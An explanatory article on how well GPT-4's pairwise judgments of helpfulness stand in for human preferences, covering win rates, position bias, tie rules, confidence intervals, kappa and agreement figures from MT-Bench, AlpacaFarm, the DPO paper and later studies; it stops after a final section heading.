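# GPT-4 as a judge of helpfulness: how well its preferences stand in for human ones

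## How does GPT-4 judge which of two responses is more helpful?

Researchers use GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, to compare language models. They show it a prompt and two responses, one from each model, and it picks the more helpful response. They repeat this for a few hundred prompts and calculate a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 picks that model's response. Researchers adopted this method in 2023 because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and they used it mainly to argue that one way of fine-tuning a model works better than another.

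### Fine-tuning on human preferences

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of human writing. That writing includes misconceptions and bad advice as well as good answers, and this first stage does not single out the answer a user would want. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses.

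Good examples are laborious to write, and most people find it easier to say which of two responses is better. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one that a human annotator chose. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the model to get high scores from a reward model, a separate network fitted to the preference pairs. A penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler alternative, DPO, which trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

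Both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward r and sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by one unit, the response with the higher reward has about a 73% chance. Under this model, even a clearly better response loses some comparisons, which is one reason researchers count verdicts over many prompts instead of relying on a few.

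Researchers call the model under training a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for producing responses. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. A researcher who fine-tunes the same starting model separately with SFT, PPO and DPO gets three policies and has to find out which is best.

### Why there is no answer key

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chat assistants. One task is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, which a program can't grade like a multiple-choice test because many different posts would be good. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU score a text by its similarity to a reference text. Zheng and colleagues judged them ineffective here, since two good answers may have few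 words in common. Standard knowledge tests are not an adequate substitute either, because fine-tuned assistants and the raw models they are built from can score nearly the same, even though users strongly prefer the assistants.

Rafailov and colleagues had a true measure of success in only one experiment, where the policy had to write positive film reviews and a sentiment classifier scored them. They had no such measure for dialogue, so they used the win rate against a baseline, with GPT-4 judging in place of human readers.

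A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline, the fixed opponent that a policy's responses are compared with. In the DPO paper's dialogue experiment, the baseline was the response that human annotators had preferred in the test data, a public set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. A policy with a 50% win rate there did as well as the better of two stored answers. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a low-cost test bed for fine-tuning methods, used responses from Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* used the same design for a public ranking. Other researchers compare two policies directly. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a variant of DPO that allows for prompts on which people disagree, and compared it with plain DPO.

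Using a common baseline also takes fewer match-ups: 11 for eleven policies, rather than the 55 needed to compare every pair.

### From prompts to verdicts

Researchers start with prompts that were not in the policies' training data. Dubois and colleagues mixed 805 instructions from five existing test sets to resemble the requests people had typed into a public demo. Rafailov and colleagues used the one-exchange conversations in the test portion of Anthropic's data.

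Each policy then generates a response to every prompt at a chosen sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into picking each word. The DPO paper reports results across temperatures from 0 to 1, because a policy can do well at one temperature and poorly at another. In its summarisation experiment, PPO did best at temperature 0 and could do no better than the untuned model at high temperatures.

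Next the researcher pastes the prompt and the two responses into a template, called the judge prompt, and sends it to GPT-4. The DPO paper's short template for dialogue opens with the question "For the following query to a chatbot, which response is more helpful?" and then gives the query, response A and response B. GPT-4 has to write a one-sentence comparison and then, on a new line, either A or B. The template doesn't define "helpful" or allow ties.

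The MT-Bench template is several times as long as the DPO paper's prompt. GPT-4 must act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, and it must not favour a response for its position, its length or the assistant's name. It may answer C for a tie. The DPO prompt covers only helpfulness, whereas the MT-Bench template includes it as one of six factors and gives no weights for them.

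Rafailov and colleagues found that the prompt's wording affects GPT-4's win rates. They used gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 snapshot, as their judge. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 26 March 2026 as the date for withdrawing that model from the API and recommends gpt-5 or gpt-4.1 in its place. The earlier human checks do not establish how reliable either replacement is as a judge.

A script then reads the letter at the end of GPT-4's reply. This rarely fails with GPT-4. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, every reply had the right format. Weaker judges broke the format more often. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, did so in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases depending on the template, often by stating its choice in a full sentence that the script could not read. Dubois and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes replied that neither response was better, although the instructions required a choice. Dropping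 such replies could bias the results, because a judge probably avoids choosing most often when the two responses are closest in quality.

### Answer order and ties

GPT-4's verdict can depend on which response comes first. On pairs of very similar answers, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Researchers handle this order effect in one of two ways.

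The cheap way to handle GPT-4's position bias is to randomize the order of the two responses for each prompt, as the DPO and AlpacaFarm papers did. Neither policy then gains from the bias on average, but the bias still shrinks the measured difference between them. Suppose GPT-4 would prefer one policy's response in 60% of comparisons on merit, but in 30% of comparisons it picks the first response regardless of merit. The policy's expected win rate is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%, or 57%.

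The more careful method is to have GPT-4 judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. A response wins only if GPT-4 prefers it both times, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Zheng and colleagues followed this rule. Chen and colleagues, who borrowed the MT-Bench template, also let a response win if it won one round and tied the other.

Ties then need a rule of their own. Chen and colleagues gave each policy half a point:

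win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

By this formula, a policy with 135 wins, 60 ties and 105 losses has a win rate of 55%. Leaving out ties raises it to 56%, and counting only outright wins lowers it to 45%, which looks like a defeat. In the biased judge example, counting each tie as half a win gives 57% again, while leaving out the pairs with conflicting verdicts recovers the 60%. Two papers can therefore report different win rates from identical verdicts, so readers need to know the tie rule as much as the baseline.

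### How precise is a win rate?

The prompts in a test are a sample from all those that users might send, so the win rate carries sampling error. Consider a policy that wins 165 of 300 comparisons, with no ties. Its win rate p is 0.55, and the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/300) ≈ 0.55 ± 0.056

or roughly 49% to 61%. The interval includes 50%, so the result is compatible with two equally good policies. With 1,200 comparisons and the same win rate it would shrink to about 52% to 58%, and the advantage would be reasonably secure.

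Margins of this size are normal when both responses come from fine-tuned versions of the same model. Chen and colleagues reported twelve GPT-4 win rates for their methods against DPO, ranging from 50.67% to 61.07%. In a test with 300 prompts, the win rate must reach about 56% before its confidence interval excludes 50%, and seven of the twelve are lower than that. All twelve are above 50%, which is some evidence that the methods beat DPO, but a single win rate of 53% or 54% on a few hundred prompts is weak evidence.

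The interval also doesn't account for the larger concern that GPT-4 may have preferences people don't share. It estimates only how much the win rate might change if GPT-4 judged a new set of prompts. Using more prompts would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct for those preferences.

### What "helpful" leaves undefined

GPT-4 has to weigh different qualities against one another and give its verdict as a single letter. For example, it may have to choose between an accurate but curt response and a friendly, detailed one that is wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their own study combines accuracy, relevance and creativity, which are separate dimensions of helpfulness, into one metric.

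One of the sample judgments that Chen and colleagues printed shows that a response can win despite a factual error. A dog owner asks about a US Food and Drug Administration investigation into a possible link between certain diets and canine heart disease. The winning response falsely claims that there has been only one case of the disease in dogs, and towards the end it starts to sound like a pet-food seller. GPT-4's explanation praises the response for addressing the question directly and for its reassuring, balanced tone, but doesn't mention the false claim, although the judge prompt names accuracy as a factor. The losing response was also poor, padded with brand names, and a careful human might well have made the same choice. But the win rate counts the result as one win, the same as for a response that was correct throughout.

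Human annotators work with a similarly loose idea of helpfulness. The guidelines that Dubois and colleagues gave their crowdworkers suggest considering whether a response is helpful, naturally written and factually accurate, and which response they like better aesthetically, but leave the decision to the annotator's own judgment and preference. So when GPT-4 matches human choices, it matches an overall impression. This makes even a gain confirmed by people hard to interpret. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, PPO raised the human win rate, but it also made the responses much longer and more detailed. In Stanford CRFM's *alpaca farm* (2023), the post presenting the project, the researchers wrote that they did not know how much of the improvement came from style and how much from factuality or correctness.

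### What a verdict costs

The main argument for accepting such a crude judge is its low price. Dubois and colleagues put the price of 1,000 comparisons at $300 with human labels and $12 with simulated ones. Having people evaluate one model on the 805 instructions cost them $242, while the same evaluation would cost about $10 at the simulated rate. Checking twenty versions of a policy during tuning would cost more than $4,800 with human labels and less than $200 with simulated ones, which also require no recruiting.

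AlpacaFarm's $12 covered a pool of thirteen simulated annotators, each a combination of a model and a prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, so the $12 is not the price of GPT-4's judgments alone, though it is often taken for that. To save money, the researchers also packed several comparisons into one request to GPT-4. Using only GPT-4 and judging every pair separately in both orders would have cost more at 2023 prices.

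Pay for human annotators also varies. The AlpacaFarm crowdworkers earned a median of $21 an hour, while Zheng and colleagues paid their annotators, mostly graduate students, $20 for 20 questions, or around $35 an hour. GPT-4 saves a lot of money compared with any of these figures, but the saving is only worthwhile if GPT-4 tends to choose the responses people would have chosen.

### Agreement and kappa

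The usual test of how well GPT-4's preferences stand in for human ones is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two annotators, human or model, make the same choice. Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that two randomly selected judges, one of each type, agree on a randomly selected question. Agreement between two humans is called inter-annotator agreement. Some studies instead compare GPT-4 with a pooled label, such as the majority vote of three people.

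Raw agreement flatters everyone, because two annotators who guess will still coincide half the time when there are two options, and a third of the time when a tie is a third, equally likely option. Kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement pₒ and the agreement pₑ that chance alone would produce,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of their A/B choices, and each picks A half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. They have covered two fifths of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement.

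The same 70% agreement can be barely above chance. If one policy is so strong that both annotators choose its response 80% of the time, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons even if their choices on individual prompts were unrelated, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.06.

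## How often does GPT-4 choose the same response as a human annotator?

In the main 2023 studies, GPT-4 chose the same response as a human annotator in 64% to 87% of comparisons. Where several people judged the same responses, they agreed with each other about as often. Much of the range comes from how each study handled ties and how different the competing models were, so an agreement rate means little unless the reader knows how the test was designed.

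### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng and colleagues ran the best-known test on the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench. The questions were answered by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three smaller open models (Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B). GPT-4 judged every pair of answers. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each judged answers to at least 20 randomly chosen questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. They read almost the same instructions as GPT-4, plus a request to use the tie button sparingly. They could skip up to five questions if unsure, and they could look at a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions. Both allowances probably raised agreement a little by reducing guessing.

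The second test used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better response. The researchers drew 3,000 single-turn votes at random from the 30,000 they had collected and had GPT-4 judge the same conversations. The Arena data can't be used to measure how often humans agree with each other, because visitors judged only their own conversations.

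| Test | Ties | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | left out | 85% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | counted | 66% | 63% |
| MT-Bench, second turn | left out | 85% | 82% |
| MT-Bench, second turn | counted | 66% | 67% |
| Chatbot Arena | left out | 87% | no data |
| Chatbot Arena | counted | 64% | no data |

On first turns, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often (85% of 859 votes) than people agreed with each other (81% of 479 votes). The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0 to 8 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same people and questions recur throughout the data. On second turns with ties counted, two humans agreed marginally more often than GPT-4 and a human did. We can conclude only that the two rates of agreement are about equal.

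### What the higher figures leave out

The lower figures cover all votes, including ties, and count GPT-4's conflicting verdicts as ties. The higher figures cover only comparisons in which both judges named a winner. On first turns, this excludes 484 of the 1,343 votes (36%) used to compare GPT-4 with a person, and a similar share of those used to compare two people.

The published percentages give a rough breakdown of those 484 votes. GPT-4 and the graduate students agreed on about 886 votes (66% of 1,343), including about 730 where both named a winner (85% of 859). The other 156 or so agreements must be shared ties. That leaves about 328 of the 484 votes, on which one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner. The two judges picked opposite winners on only about 129 votes, or one in ten overall, so most of their disagreements were about whether there was a winner at all.

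Part of the drop from 85% to 66% occurs because chance agreement is lower with three options than with two. After correcting for chance, agreement still falls, from a kappa of 0.70 to 0.49.

Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. In the Arena data, GPT-3.5 matched people on 83% of non-tied votes, Claude on 84% and GPT-4 on 87%. With ties counted, the figures fell to 54%, 53% and 64%. The weaker judges changed their verdicts more often when the answers swapped positions, and each reversal counted as a tie, so the non-tied figures exclude it. Only about half of GPT-3.5's comparisons with a human remained (1,567 of 3,061), compared with 63% of GPT-4's. A judge can therefore score well on non-tied votes even if it is consistent only when the better answer is obvious.

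### Why AlpacaFarm's figures are lower

Dubois and colleagues found much lower agreement in AlpacaFarm, even though they had selected annotators who agreed with their own judgments. They tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 questions for which most of the paper's five student authors had chosen the same answer, and kept the 16 who matched those answers more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That worker may well have been careless, but removing people who disagree with GPT-4 also slightly raises the agreement rate that the study set out to measure.

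AlpacaFarm's pool of 13 simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of comparisons. A crowdworker held out of the vote matched it on 66%. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%, though that figure is probably a little high because it is the best of several. The pool did worse partly because the researchers wanted it to imitate the variety among people, so they told one of its GPT-4 annotators to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones.

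Most of the distance from MT-Bench's 85% probably comes from the lack of a tie option. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers could mark a response as only "slightly better", and did so for around 18% of pairs, but the researchers then treated the mark as an ordinary preference. Close calls therefore stayed in. Suppose the MT-Bench judges had also had to pick a winner every time, and that GPT-4 and the human had agreed by luck on half of the 484 votes that the 85% leaves out. Their agreement rate would have been

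(730 + 242) / 1,343 ≈ 72%

and the same assumption takes the rate between two humans from 81% to about 71%. On this rough estimate, forced choice accounts for around two thirds of the gap between the two studies.

The responses in AlpacaFarm were also closer in quality. MT-Bench included pairs as lopsided as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, a model without any fine-tuning. In AlpacaFarm's main set of preference pairs, both responses were samples from the same fine-tuned model, and some differed only in punctuation. Zheng and colleagues broke down their non-tied votes by pair of models and found that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% when the models were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was far stronger.

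The same pattern holds for single comparisons. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested gpt-4-0314 on 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI had released the pairs with each human evaluator's choice and confidence.

| The evaluator thought one summary was | Pairs | GPT-4 chose the same one |
|---|---|---|
| possibly better | 1,273 | 61% |
| likely better | 1,227 | 73% |
| very likely better | 964 | 75% |
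| definitely better | 1,536 | 81% |
| all pairs | 5,000 | 73% |

A researcher using one judge and one dataset could therefore report agreement anywhere from 61% to 81%, depending on which pairs they tested. These figures apply only loosely to helpfulness, since summary quality is a narrower criterion. Hu and colleagues also showed GPT-4 the summaries in only one order, although their pilot had found that order affects its choices.

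Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. On MT-Bench's first turns, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 92% of non-tied votes and with the recruited judges on 85%. The 92% is based on only 201 votes, but a gap in that direction is unsurprising, because people who design a test and write the judge's instructions are likely to judge answers by similar criteria. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers could judge by their own taste. Neither study had graduate students and crowdworkers label the same pairs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

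Researchers who fine-tune one base model in several ways are mostly comparing closely matched models. For them, the agreement rates of 65% to 68% in AlpacaFarm, or the 70% that MT-Bench found for evenly matched models, are a better guide than 85%.

### Weaker results

*QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning large models with little memory, included one of the earliest checks of GPT-4 against people. GPT-4 and three crowdworkers each compared chatbots' responses to 80 prompts, picking the better response or a tie. GPT-4's agreement with the crowdworkers' majority vote had a kappa of 0.25, about half the 0.49 that MT-Bench's figures imply when ties are counted.

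The paper also turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other, and compared GPT-4's ranking of the models with the human one. The rank correlation was 0.55 by Spearman's measure and 0.43 by Kendall's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of the disagreement comes from Guanaco-7B, the smallest of the paper's own fine-tuned models, which people ranked third of eight and GPT-4 ranked last. The two rankings of the other seven models differ only in the order of two neighbours, ChatGPT and Guanaco-13B.

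That one disagreement is large. Guanaco-7B should beat Vicuna-13B in about 54% of comparisons according to the human ratings, but in about 37% according to GPT-4's, so a researcher choosing between the two models would have got opposite answers from humans and GPT-4.

Agreement was lower still in a study of persuasive writing. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) fine-tuned models to write texts that would increase support for Hong Kong's democracy protesters. Thirty people recruited online then chose the better text for that purpose in each of 200 pairs, with an average of three annotators per pair. Kappa was 0.17 between humans and 0.22 between humans and GPT-4. If the choices split evenly between the two texts, those values correspond to raw agreement of about 59% and 61%, compared with 50% by chance.

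Lin and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 is a reasonable surrogate for human annotators because it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. But when people barely agree, a judge needs very little skill to match that level of agreement. Whether human agreement is the right standard is a separate question. The result also concerns persuasion, so it gives no direct estimate of agreement on helpfulness.

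Sadhu, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024), in *ATHENA*, did ask about helpfulness, and compared it with safety on the same material. Their subject was AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. GPT-4-Turbo, in its April 2024 version, and three human annotators rated records of what an agent had done:

| | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, GPT-4-Turbo and a human | 0.74 | 0.38 |
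| Kappa, two humans | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Sadhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotators, who did not share a definition of helpfulness. This is consistent with the results, since agreement between humans fell almost as far as agreement with the judge. The study had only 30 test cases, and its judges rated one record at a time instead of choosing between two, so its values are not directly comparable with those from pairwise tests. Comparing the two columns is more informative, because only the question differed between them, with the same annotators, judge and agent.

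### How agreement varies by task

The broadest evidence comes from JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already labelled. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, gave eleven language models the annotators' original instructions where these were available and compared the labels. In the 2025 revision of the paper, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, had the highest average agreement on tasks with fixed categories, tied with the open model Llama-3.1-70B. The average kappa was only 0.28, and it conceals a very wide spread:

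| Dataset | What the judge had to assess | GPT-4o's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | instruction following | 0.84 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | instruction following, on items built to mislead | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat | toxicity | 0.49 |
| Medical-safety | safety of medical answers | 0.01 |
| DICES-990 | safety of conversations | −0.24 |

A negative kappa means that GPT-4o agreed with people less often than chance would predict. The DICES result is compatible with the high agreement on safety in the agent study because "safety" covers different questions in the two. It is often plain from the record whether an agent took a risky action, while whether a remark in a conversation is unsafe depends more on who is reading. On DICES-990, even a single human annotator's kappa with the pooled label was only 0.27. Human disagreement does not explain every low score, however. On Topical Chat, a set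 of dialogue responses, a single annotator's kappa with the pooled label was 0.58, while GPT-4o's was only 0.05.

On tasks with graded scores, all the models agreed more with non-expert annotators than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which language models also pick up, though they call this speculative. The models also matched people better on human-written text than on model-written text, and a win rate depends on comparing two model-written texts. The researchers left a systematic study of pairwise preferences for later, so JUDGE-BENCH does not measure how often GPT-4o picks the more helpful of two responses. It does show that good agreement on one task is weak evidence about agreement on another, and Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human labels for each new task.

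### Pairwise studies from 2026

Newer studies of pairwise choices mostly use models other than GPT-4 as judges, and their agreement rates fall in the same broad range. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) comes closest to testing helpfulness directly. For each of 175 pairs of dialogues, two annotators chose the system that a user would find more satisfying, considering helpfulness, tone, clarity, responsiveness and fit with the user's style. The model judges were OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemma 4.

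With ties counted, the judges agreed with people on 59% of ratings on average, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 47%. Without ties, the rates rose to 76% and 65%. People called a tie in 22% of their ratings, GPT-5-mini in 7% of pairs and Gemma 4 in fewer than 1%. The split over ties in the MT-Bench votes therefore persisted three years later, now with judges that almost always name a winner. The two judges agreed with each other on 74% of pairs, and on those they matched people's non-tied choices 83% of the time, so disagreement between the judges is a useful warning sign.

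In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared 96 pairs of conversations and their final answers, and marked 39 pairs as equally good. On the other 57, their choice matched the ranking from a language-model judge 41 times, or 72%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 82%. This agreement rate excludes the ties, which made up 41% of an already small sample.

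Some recent studies compare the judge only with the annotators' combined label. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people voted on each of 400 pairs of dialogues between a caregiver and a person with dementia. Although the raters often disagreed with each other, the judge matched the majority label on 81% of pairs (kappa 0.64), which is high for a test with three possible labels. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which was about the persuasiveness of arguments, the judge matched the majority on 72% of pairs, while two individual annotators agreed on 56%. The 16-point gap overstates the judge's advantage, because a majority vote cancels out some individual quirks, which makes it easier to match than one person's choice.

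Since human agreement varies this much, a study needs to measure it on its own task. *MindTailor* (2026), which tested a system for emotional support, instead used MT-Bench's rates of agreement between humans, 63% with ties and 81% without, as its reference points. Those rates come mostly from graduate students comparing six chatbots from 2023. In the dialogue study with GPT-5-mini, humans agreed with each other 47% of the time with ties and 65% without, so a judge there could have scored well below MT-Bench's rates and still agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other.

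## What did the human check behind the DPO paper's win rates show?

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to judge pairs of summaries that GPT-4 had also judged. GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers about as often as they agreed with each other. But GPT-4 gave all three policies in the study lower win rates than the volunteers did, and with one of its two prompts it leaned towards PPO where the volunteers preferred DPO. The volunteers saw only summaries, so the paper's results on helpfulness in dialogue had no human check.

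### The win rates in question

The paper's main practical claim was that DPO performs at least as well as PPO and is simpler. Two of its experiments relied on gpt-4-0314's judgments for evidence.

In one experiment, the policies summarised Reddit posts. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model, a version of the open model GPT-J trained on human-written summaries, and GPT-4 compared their output with summaries that people had written. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. The researchers then tried the same policies on news articles, which neither had been trained on. GPT-4 mostly preferred the reference summaries, but DPO still did better than PPO, winning 36% of comparisons against PPO's 26% at temperature 0.

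In the other experiment, policies built from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, answered single queries to a chatbot, on anything from astrophysics to relationship advice. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the ones that human annotators had chosen in the dataset. It did about as well as Best of 128, a compute-heavy method that generates 128 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. This experiment had no working PPO policy. The researchers found no prompt or temperature at which a public one beat the untuned Pythia model, and used Best of 128 as a rough stand-in.

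### How the study worked

For the human study, Rafailov and colleagues chose three policies from the Reddit experiment that they expected to differ widely in quality: DPO at temperature 0.25, SFT at temperature 0.25, and PPO at temperature 1. They compared each with PPO at temperature 0, PPO's best setting, using 150 pairs for DPO, 125 for SFT, and 100 for PPO at temperature 1. Two volunteers judged each DPO and PPO pair, but only one judged each SFT pair because raters were scarce.

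The volunteers were students, recent graduates and visitors at Stanford, where the researchers worked, and most had a background in computer science. Each judged 25 pairs of summaries in an online survey. One finished too late to count, which left 24 people and 600 judgments. The survey had an "I can't tell" button and asked people to use it only for nearly identical summaries. They used it about 1% of the time, and the researchers dropped those answers.

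The totals imply that about eleven people judged the DPO pairs, eight the PPO pairs and five the SFT pairs. With so few raters, one person's taste can shift a win rate. A rater who picked DPO in 20 of 25 pairs, rather than the typical 14 or 15, would have raised its win rate by two points.

The researchers had GPT-4 judge the pairs with two prompts. In the simple prompt, they asked which summary better covered the most important points of the post, the same question the volunteers answered. In the concise prompt, they added "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and a reminder that a good summary is precise and concise. They tried the concise prompt because, with the simple one, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

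### The results

| | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, humans | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Agreement, concise prompt and a human | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement, simple prompt and a human | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, two humans | 65% | no data | 87% |

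Rafailov and colleagues concluded from the agreement rates that GPT-4 is a reasonable proxy for human evaluation. On the DPO pairs, GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer on 67% or 70% of judgments, about as often as two volunteers agreed with each other (65%). The human figure comes from roughly 125 pairs and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference is too small to show that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other.

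Most of the higher agreement on the PPO pairs, 85% and 86%, comes from the lopsided match, in which always picking the temperature-0 summary would have given 83%. By the table's figures, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only slightly higher between GPT-4 and a human on the PPO pairs than on the more closely matched DPO pairs. It is 0.40 against 0.33 with the concise prompt, and 0.45 against 0.41 with the simple one. For two humans, kappa is 0.54 on the PPO pairs and 0.28 on the DPO pairs. Each of these kappas could easily be off by 0.1 or more, because it is based on only 100 to 150 pairs.

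Humans and GPT-4 with either prompt ranked DPO first, SFT second and PPO at temperature 1 last. They disagreed about where to place PPO at temperature 0, the opponent all three were compared against. Humans and GPT-4 with the concise prompt placed it just below DPO, but GPT-4 with the simple prompt placed it just above, which would have reversed the paper's main comparison.

### Which differences are larger than chance

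If each of the 150 DPO pairs is counted once, the human win rate of 58% has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 150), or about 4 points, and a 95% interval of about 50% to 66%. Most pairs had a second rater, whose judgments narrow the interval to about 52% to 64%. The volunteers' preference for DPO was therefore probably real, though modest. GPT-4's win rates for DPO have intervals of 46% to 62% with the concise prompt and 39% to 55% with the simple one. Both intervals include 50%, so GPT-4's judgments showed no clear winner with either prompt.

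The standard error of the gap between GPT-4's win rate and the humans' is calculated differently, because both judged the same pairs and only their disagreements can create a gap. If they disagree on a share d of n pairs and their win rates differ by g, the standard error of the gap is √((d − g²)/n). For DPO with the simple prompt, the standard error is √((0.30 − 0.11²)/150), or about 4.4 points.

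| Policy | Prompt | Human win rate minus GPT-4's | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | simple | 11 points | 4.4 |
| DPO | concise | 4 points | 4.7 |
| SFT | simple | 16 points | 4.1 |
| SFT | concise | 11 points | 4.0 |
| PPO at temperature 1 | simple | 4 points | 3.7 |
| PPO at temperature 1 | concise | 5 points | 3.8 |

Three of the six gaps are more than twice their standard error, which supports the conclusion that GPT-4 undervalued DPO with the simple prompt and SFT with both prompts. The other three gaps could be chance, but all six have the same sign, so GPT-4 seems to have liked the temperature-0 PPO summaries more than the volunteers did. A preference for longer summaries would explain this if the PPO summaries were longer. They are longer in two of the three sample pairs in the paper's appendix, but three samples are too few to show whether they were longer overall.

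GPT-4 matched the human volunteers less closely on SFT than on DPO, though the SFT result has received less attention. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 chose SFT over PPO in 32% of comparisons, with an interval of 24% to 40%. A researcher who had only these verdicts would report that reinforcement learning clearly improved the summaries. The volunteers chose SFT in 43% of comparisons, with an interval of 34% to 52%, so they may have preferred PPO only slightly, or not at all.

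### Choosing between the prompts

On the DPO pairs, the simple prompt matched the volunteers' individual choices 70% of the time and the other prompt 67%. The difference is about eight judgments out of 272 and could easily be due to chance. The simple prompt gave a win rate of 47% and the other gave 54%, on opposite sides of 50%. A judge can agree with people more often and still give a less accurate win rate if its errors mostly favor one side, while another judge's more frequent errors cancel out.

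Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. They were closer for DPO and SFT but one percentage point further away for PPO at temperature 1. The choice also favored DPO, the researchers' own method, which would have lost to PPO with the simple prompt. That is only weak grounds for suspicion, because the volunteers gave DPO a higher win rate than either prompt did. A stronger objection is that the researchers chose the prompt and reported its fit on the same pairs, so the fit would probably be somewhat worse on new ones.

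Oddly, too, GPT-4 agreed more closely with the volunteers when given the concise prompt, though they had never been told to value concision. The extra wording probably offset GPT-4's preference for longer summaries. If so, there is little reason to expect the same wording to suit another judge, or a task where people want detail.

Even for summaries, the human study tested a slightly different comparison from the main results. The 61% and 57% win rates came from comparing a policy's summary with a human-written one, whereas models wrote both summaries in every pair in the human study. The study did not check whether GPT-4's preferences match people's when comparing human summaries with machine ones, or when comparing summaries of news articles.

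The DPO paper left the best way of eliciting judgments from a model to future work. In *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2024) tested a range of models and prompts against human labels on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. They found that the prompt made a significant difference and called the judges' alignment with human evaluators "mediocre". They also define a judge as a model together with its prompt. By that definition, the volunteers' votes in the DPO study lend some support to gpt-4-0314 with the concise prompt, and much less to GPT-4 in general.

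Later papers have varied the judge's prompt. *From r to Q* (2024) returned to the simple question for its GPT-4 evaluations on the same Reddit data. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) kept the concise prompt's clause about irrelevant details and also asked the judge to consider accuracy, coverage and coherence. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), which compared a new method with DPO and PPO, used GPT-4o-mini with a summary template meant to reduce GPT's bias toward longer summaries.

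### Dialogue went unchecked

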